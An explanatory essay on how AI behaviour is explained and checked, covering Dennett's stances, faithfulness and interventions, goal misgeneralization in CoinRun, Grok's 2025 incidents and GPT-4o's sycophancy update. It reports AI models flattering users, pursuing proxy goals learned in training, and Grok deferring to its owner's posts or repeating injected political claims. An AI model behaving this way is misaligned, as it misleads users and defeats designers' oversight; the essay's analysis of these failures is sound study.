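# Intentional and Anthropomorphic Explanations of AI Behaviour, and How to Check Them

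## The kinds of explanation and what it means to check one

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour answers a question such as why a program refused a loan, why a chatbot gave a false answer, or why a car braked on an empty road. People explain such behaviour in very different terms. Some point to what the system's makers wanted, while others describe the system as they would a person, with beliefs and intentions. Engineers may trace the parts and steps that produced the result. Many recent systems, especially language models, will also generate reasons for their behaviour when asked. Several of these explanations can sound right at once, and evidence that would disprove one may have no bearing on another.

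Much of the vocabulary for sorting them comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked it out on a chess computer.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a human opponent might predict the computer's next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the opponent starts from the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through every circuit until the printer types a reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice, because the machine has too many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong, such as when flood water has got into the case.

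From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and relies on what each part is for. Anyone who knows the program can follow its instructions to work out its reply to any move, much as a radio engineer predicts a circuit's behaviour from its wiring diagram by assuming that each component does its job. The prediction fails if a component breaks down.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way, which left the intentional stance. The opponent treats the computer as a rational player, ascribes goals to it (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also the opponent's own weakness for trading knights and bishops), and works out the best move for such a player. Dennett wrote that it is a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. The prediction assumes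 that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken.

Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. An opponent may call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the calculation. The choice of stance is practical. An opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the chess example to today's language models and warns that behaviour which invites talk of beliefs and goals is not evidence that a model has them. Whether successful prediction is enough to justify such talk is a separate dispute.

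The design stance is ambiguous in a way that matters for AI. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) points out that Dennett sometimes means only treating a thing as having parts with functions, whoever gave it those functions. An old iron can serve as a doorstop although nobody made it for that. At other times, as with the chess computer, he seems to mean knowing what the developers intended. Explanations of this second kind still involve beliefs and goals, but those of the developers rather than the machine.

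### A robot drives home

A stance is a way of predicting behaviour. An explanation adds a claim about what led to the behaviour, and these claims can differ widely. In an invented example, a cleaning robot that has worked in an office for nearly an hour stops, turns round and drives to its base. The people watching agree that it "wanted to recharge".

They could easily be wrong, since real robots return to their base for more than one reason. The eufy S1 Pro, for example, makes two kinds of return trip that look the same from across the room. According to eufy's support page *What should I do if my S1 Pro returns to the base*, the robot goes back when its battery drops to 10 percent and also when it has finished cleaning, to unload its dust.

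The watchers' remark is an intentional explanation because it accounts for the behaviour by beliefs, goals and intentions that they ascribe to the robot. It becomes an anthropomorphic explanation if they infer those beliefs and goals from what a human would have thought in the robot's place. A designer-based explanation appeals to what the makers wanted, or would plausibly have made the robot do. A training-history explanation appeals to the data and rewards that shaped the robot, whatever the makers wanted. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produced the behaviour, and a self-explanation gives the robot's own stated reasons.

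Now suppose the robot always leaves at about minute 60, when its charge is nearly gone. One day an experimenter secretly replaces the battery with a full one at minute 50, while much of the floor is still dirty. The table gives one specific version of each kind of explanation and the result it predicts.

| Kind of explanation | Why the robot usually leaves | What it should do after the swap |
|---|---|---|
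| Designer-based | The makers wanted it never to run flat away from its base | Keep cleaning |
| Intentional | It wants to recharge whenever it believes its charge is low, and its belief follows the true charge | Keep cleaning |
| Anthropomorphic | After nearly an hour, a human cleaner in its place would think the battery must be low | Leave at minute 60, since a cleaner who had not noticed the swap would still think so |
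| Training-history | Its training rewarded it for reaching the base within the hour, whatever its charge | Leave at minute 60 |
| Mechanistic, by voltage | A low reading from a voltage sensor starts the docking program | Keep cleaning |
| Mechanistic, by clock | A timer starts the docking program | Leave at minute 60 |
| Self-explanation | The screen displays "battery low, returning to charge" | Keep cleaning |

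Either result refutes every explanation in the table that predicted the other. If the robot leaves on a full battery, the makers may still have had their wish, but it doesn't explain this departure. If the robot keeps cleaning, that refutes both the timer explanation and the one that imagines a cleaner.

Each prediction depends as much on the details of the explanation as on its kind. The predictions in the two mechanistic rows differ, and a third mechanism is possible. *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods* (Cohen, Lynch and colleagues, 2018), a patent assigned to the robot maker iRobot, describes a method in which the robot determines how much energy it has stored. One way to do that is to keep a running count of the current that has flowed. Unless someone resets the count after the battery swap, it will still read near empty, and the robot will drive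 home with a full battery. The training explanation has variants too. If every training run used the same battery, which always ran flat after an hour, then leaving by the clock and leaving by the charge would have earned the same reward, and we could not predict from the training history alone what the robot does at minute 60.

A history of reward also does not establish what the robot wants. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* warns that although training favours behaviour that earns high reward, this does not directly imply that the system has reward as its goal, or any goal at all.

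### Plausible, faithful, checkable

"It wanted to recharge" is a plausible explanation, meaning that it convinces people. It is faithful only if it correctly describes what led the robot to leave. If a timer sent the robot home, the explanation is unfaithful but just as plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused these two properties. They said that asking people to rate an explanation can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the system reached its output would not need the explanation.

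Plausibility is not even enough to choose between rival explanations. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* used a series of scenes with the robot iCub, each with one mechanistic explanation and one in terms of mental states. The researchers aimed to make the two equally plausible. Such pairs are useful for finding out how people like to talk about a robot, but not for finding out what caused its behaviour.

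Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that people can read simplifies the process it describes, so it will be inaccurate somewhere. Users need to know whether it is accurate enough for their task and type of input. Nobody can observe this directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another.

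The battery swap is an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor, in the situation or inside the system, to see whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) adds the condition that the change may affect the outcome only through the factor under test. A battery swap can break this condition. If removing the old battery cuts the power, the timer restarts from zero, and a robot that goes by the clock will carry on cleaning just as a robot that goes by its charge would. The experimenter would then wrongly attribute the continued cleaning to the full battery. A second trial, removing the low battery and putting the same one back, would expose the mistake.

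Interventions matter because a factor can be present and look relevant without making any difference. The encyclopedia entry repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, if a robot runs on a timer, a low battery doesn't explain why it leaves, even if the battery is low every time, because the robot would leave anyway.

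An explanation is checkable if it rules out some result that an available test could produce. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, require that a check be able to refute the explanation and not depend on it. Explanations that appeal to wants and beliefs can easily fail to meet this requirement. Dennett observed that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise what they assumed the person knew (he must not have heard, he must not know English) before they doubt that he is rational. So if the robot leaves on a full battery, its watchers can reply that it had not noticed the new one. They may be right, but if they would have explained its staying by saying that it had noticed, the swap could not have refuted their explanation. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected all talk of wants and beliefs of this fault, and Dennett compared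 the suspicion to Molière's joke about the doctor who explains a sleeping powder by its power to bring sleep.

The remedy is to specify the ascribed belief, and where it comes from, before the test. Observers can still revise it afterwards. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, describe explanation as a process in which people form a picture of the system, meet a case that contradicts it, and adjust the picture. The adjusted picture then needs a new test. For example, if observers now hold that the robot had not noticed its new battery, they might run a trial in which its sensors plainly register the change.

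If the robot keeps cleaning after the swap, something in it follows the charge. This fits both the explanation that it has a voltage sensor and the explanation that it wants to recharge. These explanations need not conflict, since Dennett allowed people to switch stances without contradiction. But the swap did not test the further claim that the inner state is a belief in some sense that goes beyond a sensor reading. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to a tool that turns a language model's internal states into English sentences. Experiments showed that some state in the model differed between test conditions and ordinary use, but not that the state was a belief about being under test.

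The available tests also depend on who is checking the explanation. The manufacturer can read the docking program, an office manager can swap a battery, and a visitor can only watch.

### Cause and justification

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want a cause or a justification. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues separate the question "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?" In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software read a 20 km/h speed limit sign as 50. The misreading explains why the car drives at 50 km/h but doesn't justify it.

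Philosophers draw the same distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government tax on sugary drinks that will help to reduce child obesity. If the government introduced the tax for that reason, the same fact both justifies and explains it. But if some members voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the effect on obesity still justifies the tax but doesn't explain their votes.

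The robot with the timer is a similar case. At minute 60 its battery is almost empty, which justifies going home, but the timer alone makes the robot go home. Someone who mistakes this justification for the cause will wrongly expect the robot not to go home at minute 60 if its battery is full.

### Checking the answer

People who receive advice from an AI system often want to know only whether it is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions based on AI advice only as far as it lets the person verify the advice. In its main example, a system answers that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the system's answer but not refute it, because the maze may have another way through even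 if the highlighted path is faulty.

Such explanations can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images and is right 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once whether each answer is right. Someone who scores 80 percent alone can accept the AI's correct answers and sort the remaining images unaided. Their expected score is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent, which is higher than either the person or the AI would score alone.

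That seldom happens in published experiments. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 cases in which people made decisions with the help of an AI and its explanations. In 24, the explanation gave no way to verify the answer, and in 21 of those the human and AI together failed to outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they succeeded, but they also succeeded when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the pair outperformed the better of the two alone. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published, so the pattern is suggestive but is not a test of the theory.

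Whether a reader can verify an answer depends on the task as much as on the style of explanation. If a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. A system might call a film review favourable and highlight the warm phrases near the top. The highlights may be faithful, in that those phrases did produce the answer, but the answer is wrong if the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss this. When a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, no highlight can verify the prediction on the day of the decision, because the outcome also depends on events that nobody can foresee.

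An explanation can also help someone check a decision without describing how the system made it. If the robot's screen displays "battery low", a person with a voltmeter can confirm that the battery is low and that going home was sensible, even though a timer sent the robot home. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a purer, hypothetical case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although by construction the highlights contain no information about how the system reached its answers. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Fok and Weld limit their own argument to single decisions and accept that someone who has to debug a system, or judge how it will behave on new kinds of input, may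 well need an account of its actual process.

Practical guidance sometimes merges the two checks. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a design guideline that cites Fok and Weld, recommends explanations that "make clear why the system did what it did" by giving users evidence to verify its output. A highlighted path through a maze lets users verify the solution, but it does not show how the program found it. The program might have tried every turn or looked up a stored solution.

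## Explaining a decision by what the designers wanted

People often explain a system's decision by reasoning from its purpose. Suppose a bank's program refuses a customer a loan, and the customer asks an employee why. The employee has never seen how the program works but knows that the bank uses it to avoid making loans that won't be repaid. A sensible designer would have made it refuse people with heavy debts. This customer has heavy debts, so the employee says the program refused the loan because of them.

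The employee identified the system's purpose, asked what a sensible designer would have it do in this case, and gave the answer as the reason. This required no information about the program itself. Whether that reason is correct depends on how the program got its rule.

### Written rules and learned rules

If a programmer wrote "refuse if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income", the employee is probably right. The computer executes the line of code that the designer's wish led to, so a good guess about the wish is also a good guess about the mechanism. Anyone with access can check the guess by reading the code, or by entering the same application again with smaller debt payments. The guess could still be wrong if the programmer typed 4 instead of 40, or if an earlier rule about missing documents rejected the application before the program got to the debts, but someone reading the code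 would find that too.

Nobody writes such a line for a learned system. The designers supply examples or rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. Suppose the bank trains its program on past loans, and most of the past borrowers with heavy debts lived in the same few districts. Refusing applicants by district would then score almost as well as refusing them by debt. The bank wanted the same thing in either case, so the employee can't work out from its wishes which rule the program learned. A debt-free applicant from one of those districts would get the loan under the debt rule but not under the district rule.

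Training can also go wrong because the reward is a poor stand-in for the purpose. If the bank rewards its program only for avoiding bad loans, a program that refuses everybody gets a perfect score. This differs from the problem with the districts, where the examples fit several rules even though the reward may be exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two failures by the system's score. When the reward is a poor stand-in, the system does something unwanted and scores highly, whereas in goal misgeneralization it capably pursues the wrong goal in a new situation and scores badly even on the reward used to train it.

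### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' purpose. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

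The trained agent reliably reached the coin, and anyone who knew the game's purpose would have said that the agent ran right in order to get the coin. Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which proposes a formal definition of intention, concludes that the agent never intended to get the coin, since it didn't change course even when the coin was directly in front of it.

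A success rate alone could have hidden this. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels, which could fit an agent that wants the coin and often fails. So they tested a crude player that only moved right, with or without jumping, and it got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. A player who runs the length of a level will hit many coins by accident. They thought the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. They also found the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

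"It goes right" was not the only explanation that fitted, because the agent might have been making for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. Training uses these estimates to improve the agent's choices. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chooses the agent's actions had trained together on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

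In some cases, the designers' wishes don't settle what the agent should do. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in training depended on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, so whatever a designer said afterwards could not explain the agent's choice.

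The same thing happens in other games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that played Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth. The agent easily beat its opponent but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view. The heights of the ball and the opponent's bat had a correlation of 99.6 percent, so the bat's position was almost as good a guide as the ball's. Maps of which objects on the screen mattered to the agent highlighted the ball and both bats, so the agent seemed to be sensibly planning to send the ball past the opponent. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), researchers placed a villager under some tree leaves in Minecraft, and an agent called VPT attacked him as if he were a tree trunk.

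### How much training it takes to separate two goals

If training data that fit two goals cause the problem, adding data that fit only one should reduce it. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

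Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a small share of such levels may not be enough. The reward is scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the reward. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops before the agent is perfect. If it can end with any agent whose average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can end with this one. If the agent is then used in a world where a share β of situations separate the goals, and it loses more than C in each of them, its average loss there is more than βC, which can be large even if α was small. The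 proof shows that training can produce such an agent, but not that it will.

The share of unusual training levels needed varied between games. In one, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner. It learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of training levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and a developer can't know in advance how many unusual examples a new system needs.

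Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with an adversary, a program that keeps choosing training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner game, every version of this method worked even when only 1 percent of the levels available to the adversary were unusual. The method assumes the reward is reliable in those levels, and it needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, where that estimate was poor, one version did worse than ordinary training.

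Information from outside the training data can also help determine which reward is the true one. Armstrong and colleagues gave their company's proprietary algorithm data from new levels, without any rewards. It produced two candidates for the true reward, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After this one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

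Even saying that an agent "ignores" the coin may wrongly imply that it represents the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second system to decide when a CoinRun agent should get its next move from an expert. When this system was given the screen image, it requested help 11.4 percent of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen, it requested help less often with a coin present (6.1 percent) than without (13.4 percent), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, an explanation of its behaviour that mentions coins, even one that says it decided against them, attributes to the agent a distinction that only the designers make.

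### Dennett on inventors and their inventions

Long before these experiments, Dennett (1990) argued in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that inventors have no final say over what their inventions are for. He started from literary criticism, where many theorists hold that an author's opinion does not settle what a poem means, and extended this to machines. Someone may set out to build an alarm clock and make something useful only as a paperweight. If the faded label on a bottle might read either "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", it is wise to find out what the liquid does before drinking any, whatever its maker intended. Dennett concluded that the inventor is just another user, who usually knows more about the device than others but can be wrong about it.

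Dennett suggested that when a robot does something ambiguous, we can first ask what it ought to have meant, given what would make sense for it to do. If that fails, we can ask the designers. But they may have lost the plans, or the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they did not foresee and can't decipher. Dennett considered their opinions valuable but not necessarily conclusive evidence. Designers who can't explain their own system were a special case for him, but machine learning has made them the usual one, because designers of learned systems never had a plan of the finished rule.

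Dennett preferred to work out what a thing is for from what it would be good at, but this method doesn't solve the problem either. Historians identified the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, as a model of the planets because it would have been an accurate one. By that standard the CoinRun agent is a coin collector, since it collects coins extremely well in the training levels, and the mistake only becomes clear when the coin is moved. Critics, citing psychology and archaeology, have also objected that people cannot interpret artefacts simply or precisely without considering what the makers intended.

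Both sides of that dispute are mostly concerned with what an artefact is for. A designer's wishes may matter a great deal to that question without showing what caused a particular action. Those wishes also matter to users whose interests differ from the designer's. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) point out that a shopping site's recommender supposedly finds products people will like, while its designer wants them to spend more. Explaining only the recommender's choices would distract users from the designer's aim.

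They propose a stricter form of designer-based explanation and illustrate it with a robot whose designer wants it to pass some advertisements on its way to a flag. The designer has placed boxes that make another route too narrow. To explain the robot's route by the designer's wish, one has to show that every best route in the current layout passes the advertisements, and that a change the designer could make, such as removing the boxes, would allow a best route that avoids the advertisements. This makes the explanation checkable, but it relies on the robot always finding the best route to a known goal, which nobody can assume of a learned system.

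### Grok and its owner's opinions

Two incidents in 2025 publicly tested the inference. In both, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X, behaved in ways that seemed to reflect Musk's opinions.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, often posted about the same subject. The article's subheading called language models "reflections of the people who program them".

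The computer scientist Jen Golbeck based her explanation on Grok's answers, which were better evidence than Musk's opinions. She sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. As Arab News (2025) reported, she reasoned that chatbots normally vary their answers, while Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and that a mistake made it come up far more often than intended.

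She was close. xAI announced that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before users write to it. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Space Daily, Grok had told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. xAI, however, called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies. The company's account supports the claim that a written instruction caused the answers, but not the claim that the company or Musk wanted them. The chatbot's output could not settle the second claim, because it concerns what people at xAI wanted. The company also began to publish Grok's system prompts.

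In July the connection with Musk looked even more direct. Just after xAI released Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Willison (2025) showed in *Grok* that the model's visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". Other users saw the same thing. When the news agency AFP asked about the election for mayor of New York, Grok responded that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

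When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text it printed did not mention Musk. It told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The instructions for the search tool didn't mention him either. Neither gave any sign that xAI had again told Grok what to say, though that would have been a natural conclusion. Willison then asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, and this time Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. His best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and that when someone asked for its own opinion, it often searched for the owner's.

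A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. According to the company, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison's change of wording was a good test, but a small one. An order to follow Musk on political questions should have applied to both versions of the question, whereas a search triggered by the word "you" should have occurred only with the version containing that word. But chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Another user asked the original question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements, then answer "Palestine". A convincing test would repeat both wordings many times and count the searches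 for Musk's views. The Decoder reported that Grok searched for his views on abortion and immigration but not on the best type of mango. This fits either explanation, since people who wanted a chatbot to share Musk's politics would have no reason to make it follow him on non-political questions.

The system prompt text that Willison obtained contained no instruction of this kind, but the company's wishes could still have had some influence. Training might have encouraged the habit, deliberately or not, and outsiders could not inspect the training. The two incidents show that the same guess about an owner's wishes can accompany quite different mechanisms, since there was an instruction in May and apparently none in July.

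A third failure, which occurred between these two incidents, shows that an instruction can cause a result nobody wanted. On 8 July an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The Grok team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes, to find out which instructions mattered. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), three passages had led Grok to go along with hateful threads. They included an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging, and another to reflect the tone of the post.

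The designers wanted engaging replies, and by xAI's account the instruction to be engaging helped cause the posts. Yet someone who reasoned from that wish to what a sensible designer would have Grok do would not have predicted praise of Hitler. xAI's statement gives the conclusion of the ablations without the results of the individual runs, so outsiders have to trust the company. Even an owner who can rewrite the instructions may not get the behaviour he wants. Musk wrote on 12 July, as Maginative reported, that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model.

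### Explaining behaviour by its training history

In CoinRun, the training-history explanation is that the agent goes right because going right always earned the reward. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for the behaviour of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after an update in April 2025. The updated model flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

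Someone reasoning from the company's interests might say that OpenAI made the model flatter people because flattered customers come back. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, cited better intentions, saying that the company had designed the model to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that such qualities "can have unintended side effects". Neither explanation identifies what changed between one version of the model and the next.

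The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how training may have made the model more flattering. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings stand in for how helpful a response was, and users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the effect worse in some cases.

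This explanation is more informative than an appeal to the company's wishes because it names things that someone could change. It is also tentative, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, but not which change, because OpenAI had introduced and removed several at once. OpenAI had also reduced the problem by editing the system prompt before it restored the old model. This shows that a prompt can reduce flattery, but it doesn't identify the cause.

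Confirming the explanation would take retraining. OpenAI could train the same starting model with and without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and measure flattery on the same set of conversations. If the signal matters, flattery should rise as the signal gets more weight. If flattery stayed as high without the signal, that part of the explanation would be wrong. Each version would need several training runs, because runs can differ by chance. Because OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, it would also have to test the others, alone and together. An easier check would be whether users gave more thumbs up to agreeable answers than to equally accurate ones that disagreed with them. If they did, that would support one step of the explanation, but it wouldn't show that this preference had affected the model.

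OpenAI's post reports no such retraining, and nobody outside the company could do it. The CoinRun researchers were able to retrain their agent, so their explanation is better supported. When they changed how often the coin moved during training but kept the reward the same, the agent's behaviour changed as predicted.

Even when we have confirmed how a system was trained, we can't tell from that alone which rule it learned, because more than one rule can fit the same training. For example, we can't tell from the rewards in CoinRun whether the agent would stop at the wall.

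### When developers publish what they want

A defender of designer-based explanation can reply that developers now publish what they want and use those documents to train or prompt their models. OpenAI publishes a description of intended behaviour called the Model Spec, and its reward signals depend partly on whether a response follows that document. xAI publishes the system prompts that its models receive as input. If a document helped train a model or is part of its input, the designers' wishes helped produce the model's behaviour, and citing the document can explain that behaviour.

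A published document is better evidence of what the designers wanted than a guess about what a sensible designer would want, because it was written before the behaviour occurred. It can also be used to make predictions. If the Model Spec prohibits flattery and a model flatters, the explanation that the model does what its designers wanted has failed, and nobody can rescue it by revising the account of their wishes afterwards.

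OpenAI's update to GPT-4o failed in this way. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery when the update went out, but in training OpenAI weighed adherence to it alongside other considerations, including whether users liked the answers. The company did not discover the problem before release. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. Afterwards it acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them. It said that it already had extensive tests in some areas, such as safety and which instructions a model should obey when they conflict, and that it would add tests for flattery.

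Grok 4 departed from its instructions in a similar way. Its prompt included an instruction to look for sources from all sides, but in Willison's example it searched for one man's posts. A few recorded conversations can show that a model sometimes departs from its instructions, but not how often. Measuring how often requires a large set of test questions chosen in advance, repeated answers to each, and a judge who applies the document consistently.

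The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A CoinRun agent tested only on levels with the coin at the far right would score very well for following its designers' wishes. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned only to please its users would satisfy a rule about being helpful in most ordinary conversations, because most people are pleased by help. To find out whether the rule explains the chatbot's behaviour, a tester needs conversations in which helping the user and pleasing the user require different replies, such as one where a user proudly presents a business plan that has a fatal mistake.

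## Explaining a system as if a human had acted

Most people who see an AI system do something have never read its developers' documents and know nothing about its training, so they often explain its behaviour based on how they would have acted in its place.

Suppose a self-driving car is passing parked vehicles when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. The car brakes hard, and a moment later a child runs into the road. A bystander imagines herself driving and decides she would have thought a child might be chasing the ball. She then says the car braked because it expected a child, although she saw only that it braked and inferred the expectation from what she would have thought.

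She may be right about some cars, but a car that brakes for any object in its lane would also have stopped, without any information about children and balls. The two explanations make different predictions if the ball stops just outside the lane. A car that predicts that a child will follow the ball should still slow down, whereas one that reacts only to objects in its lane should drive on.

### Why people fill in the thoughts

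Jacovi and colleagues trace this habit to the folk concepts of behaviour, the categories people ordinarily use to understand actions. In their example, a car read a 20 km/h sign as 50 because of debris on its camera. People want to know how the car represented the world (it took the limit to be 50) and what caused that representation (the sign and the debris). They also recognise external causes that affected the outcome but not how the car read the sign, such as a bump that then threw the car off the road. And they compare what happened with a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

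If an explanation omits one of these, people supply it themselves, often from what they would have thought in a similar situation. For example, a tool may report that an image classifier detected whiskers in a photo of a cat. People will assume that the cat's whiskers caused the detection, but the classifier may have mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers. Those people would then be wrong about how the classifier treats other pictures with similar grass.

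People attribute humanlike behaviour even to simple systems that don't look human. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people did this with simple moving shapes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that people also credit very basic computer programs with minds, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the "ELIZA effect", after an early chatbot. Expertise offers little protection. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which students of AI, like non-experts, read humanlike mental abilities into AI behaviour, especially when the explanations were in ordinary language.

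In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) looked for anthropomorphism in what people write, since someone who denies that robots have minds may still treat them as if they did. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a wheeled machine with a gripper to a near copy of a woman. Each person then wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten chores. Most of the 1,800 explanations implied that the robot had a mental capacity. This was true for all three robots, but such explanations were more common for the more humanlike ones. People mostly mentioned perception, desires and thinking, and rarely feelings or choices.

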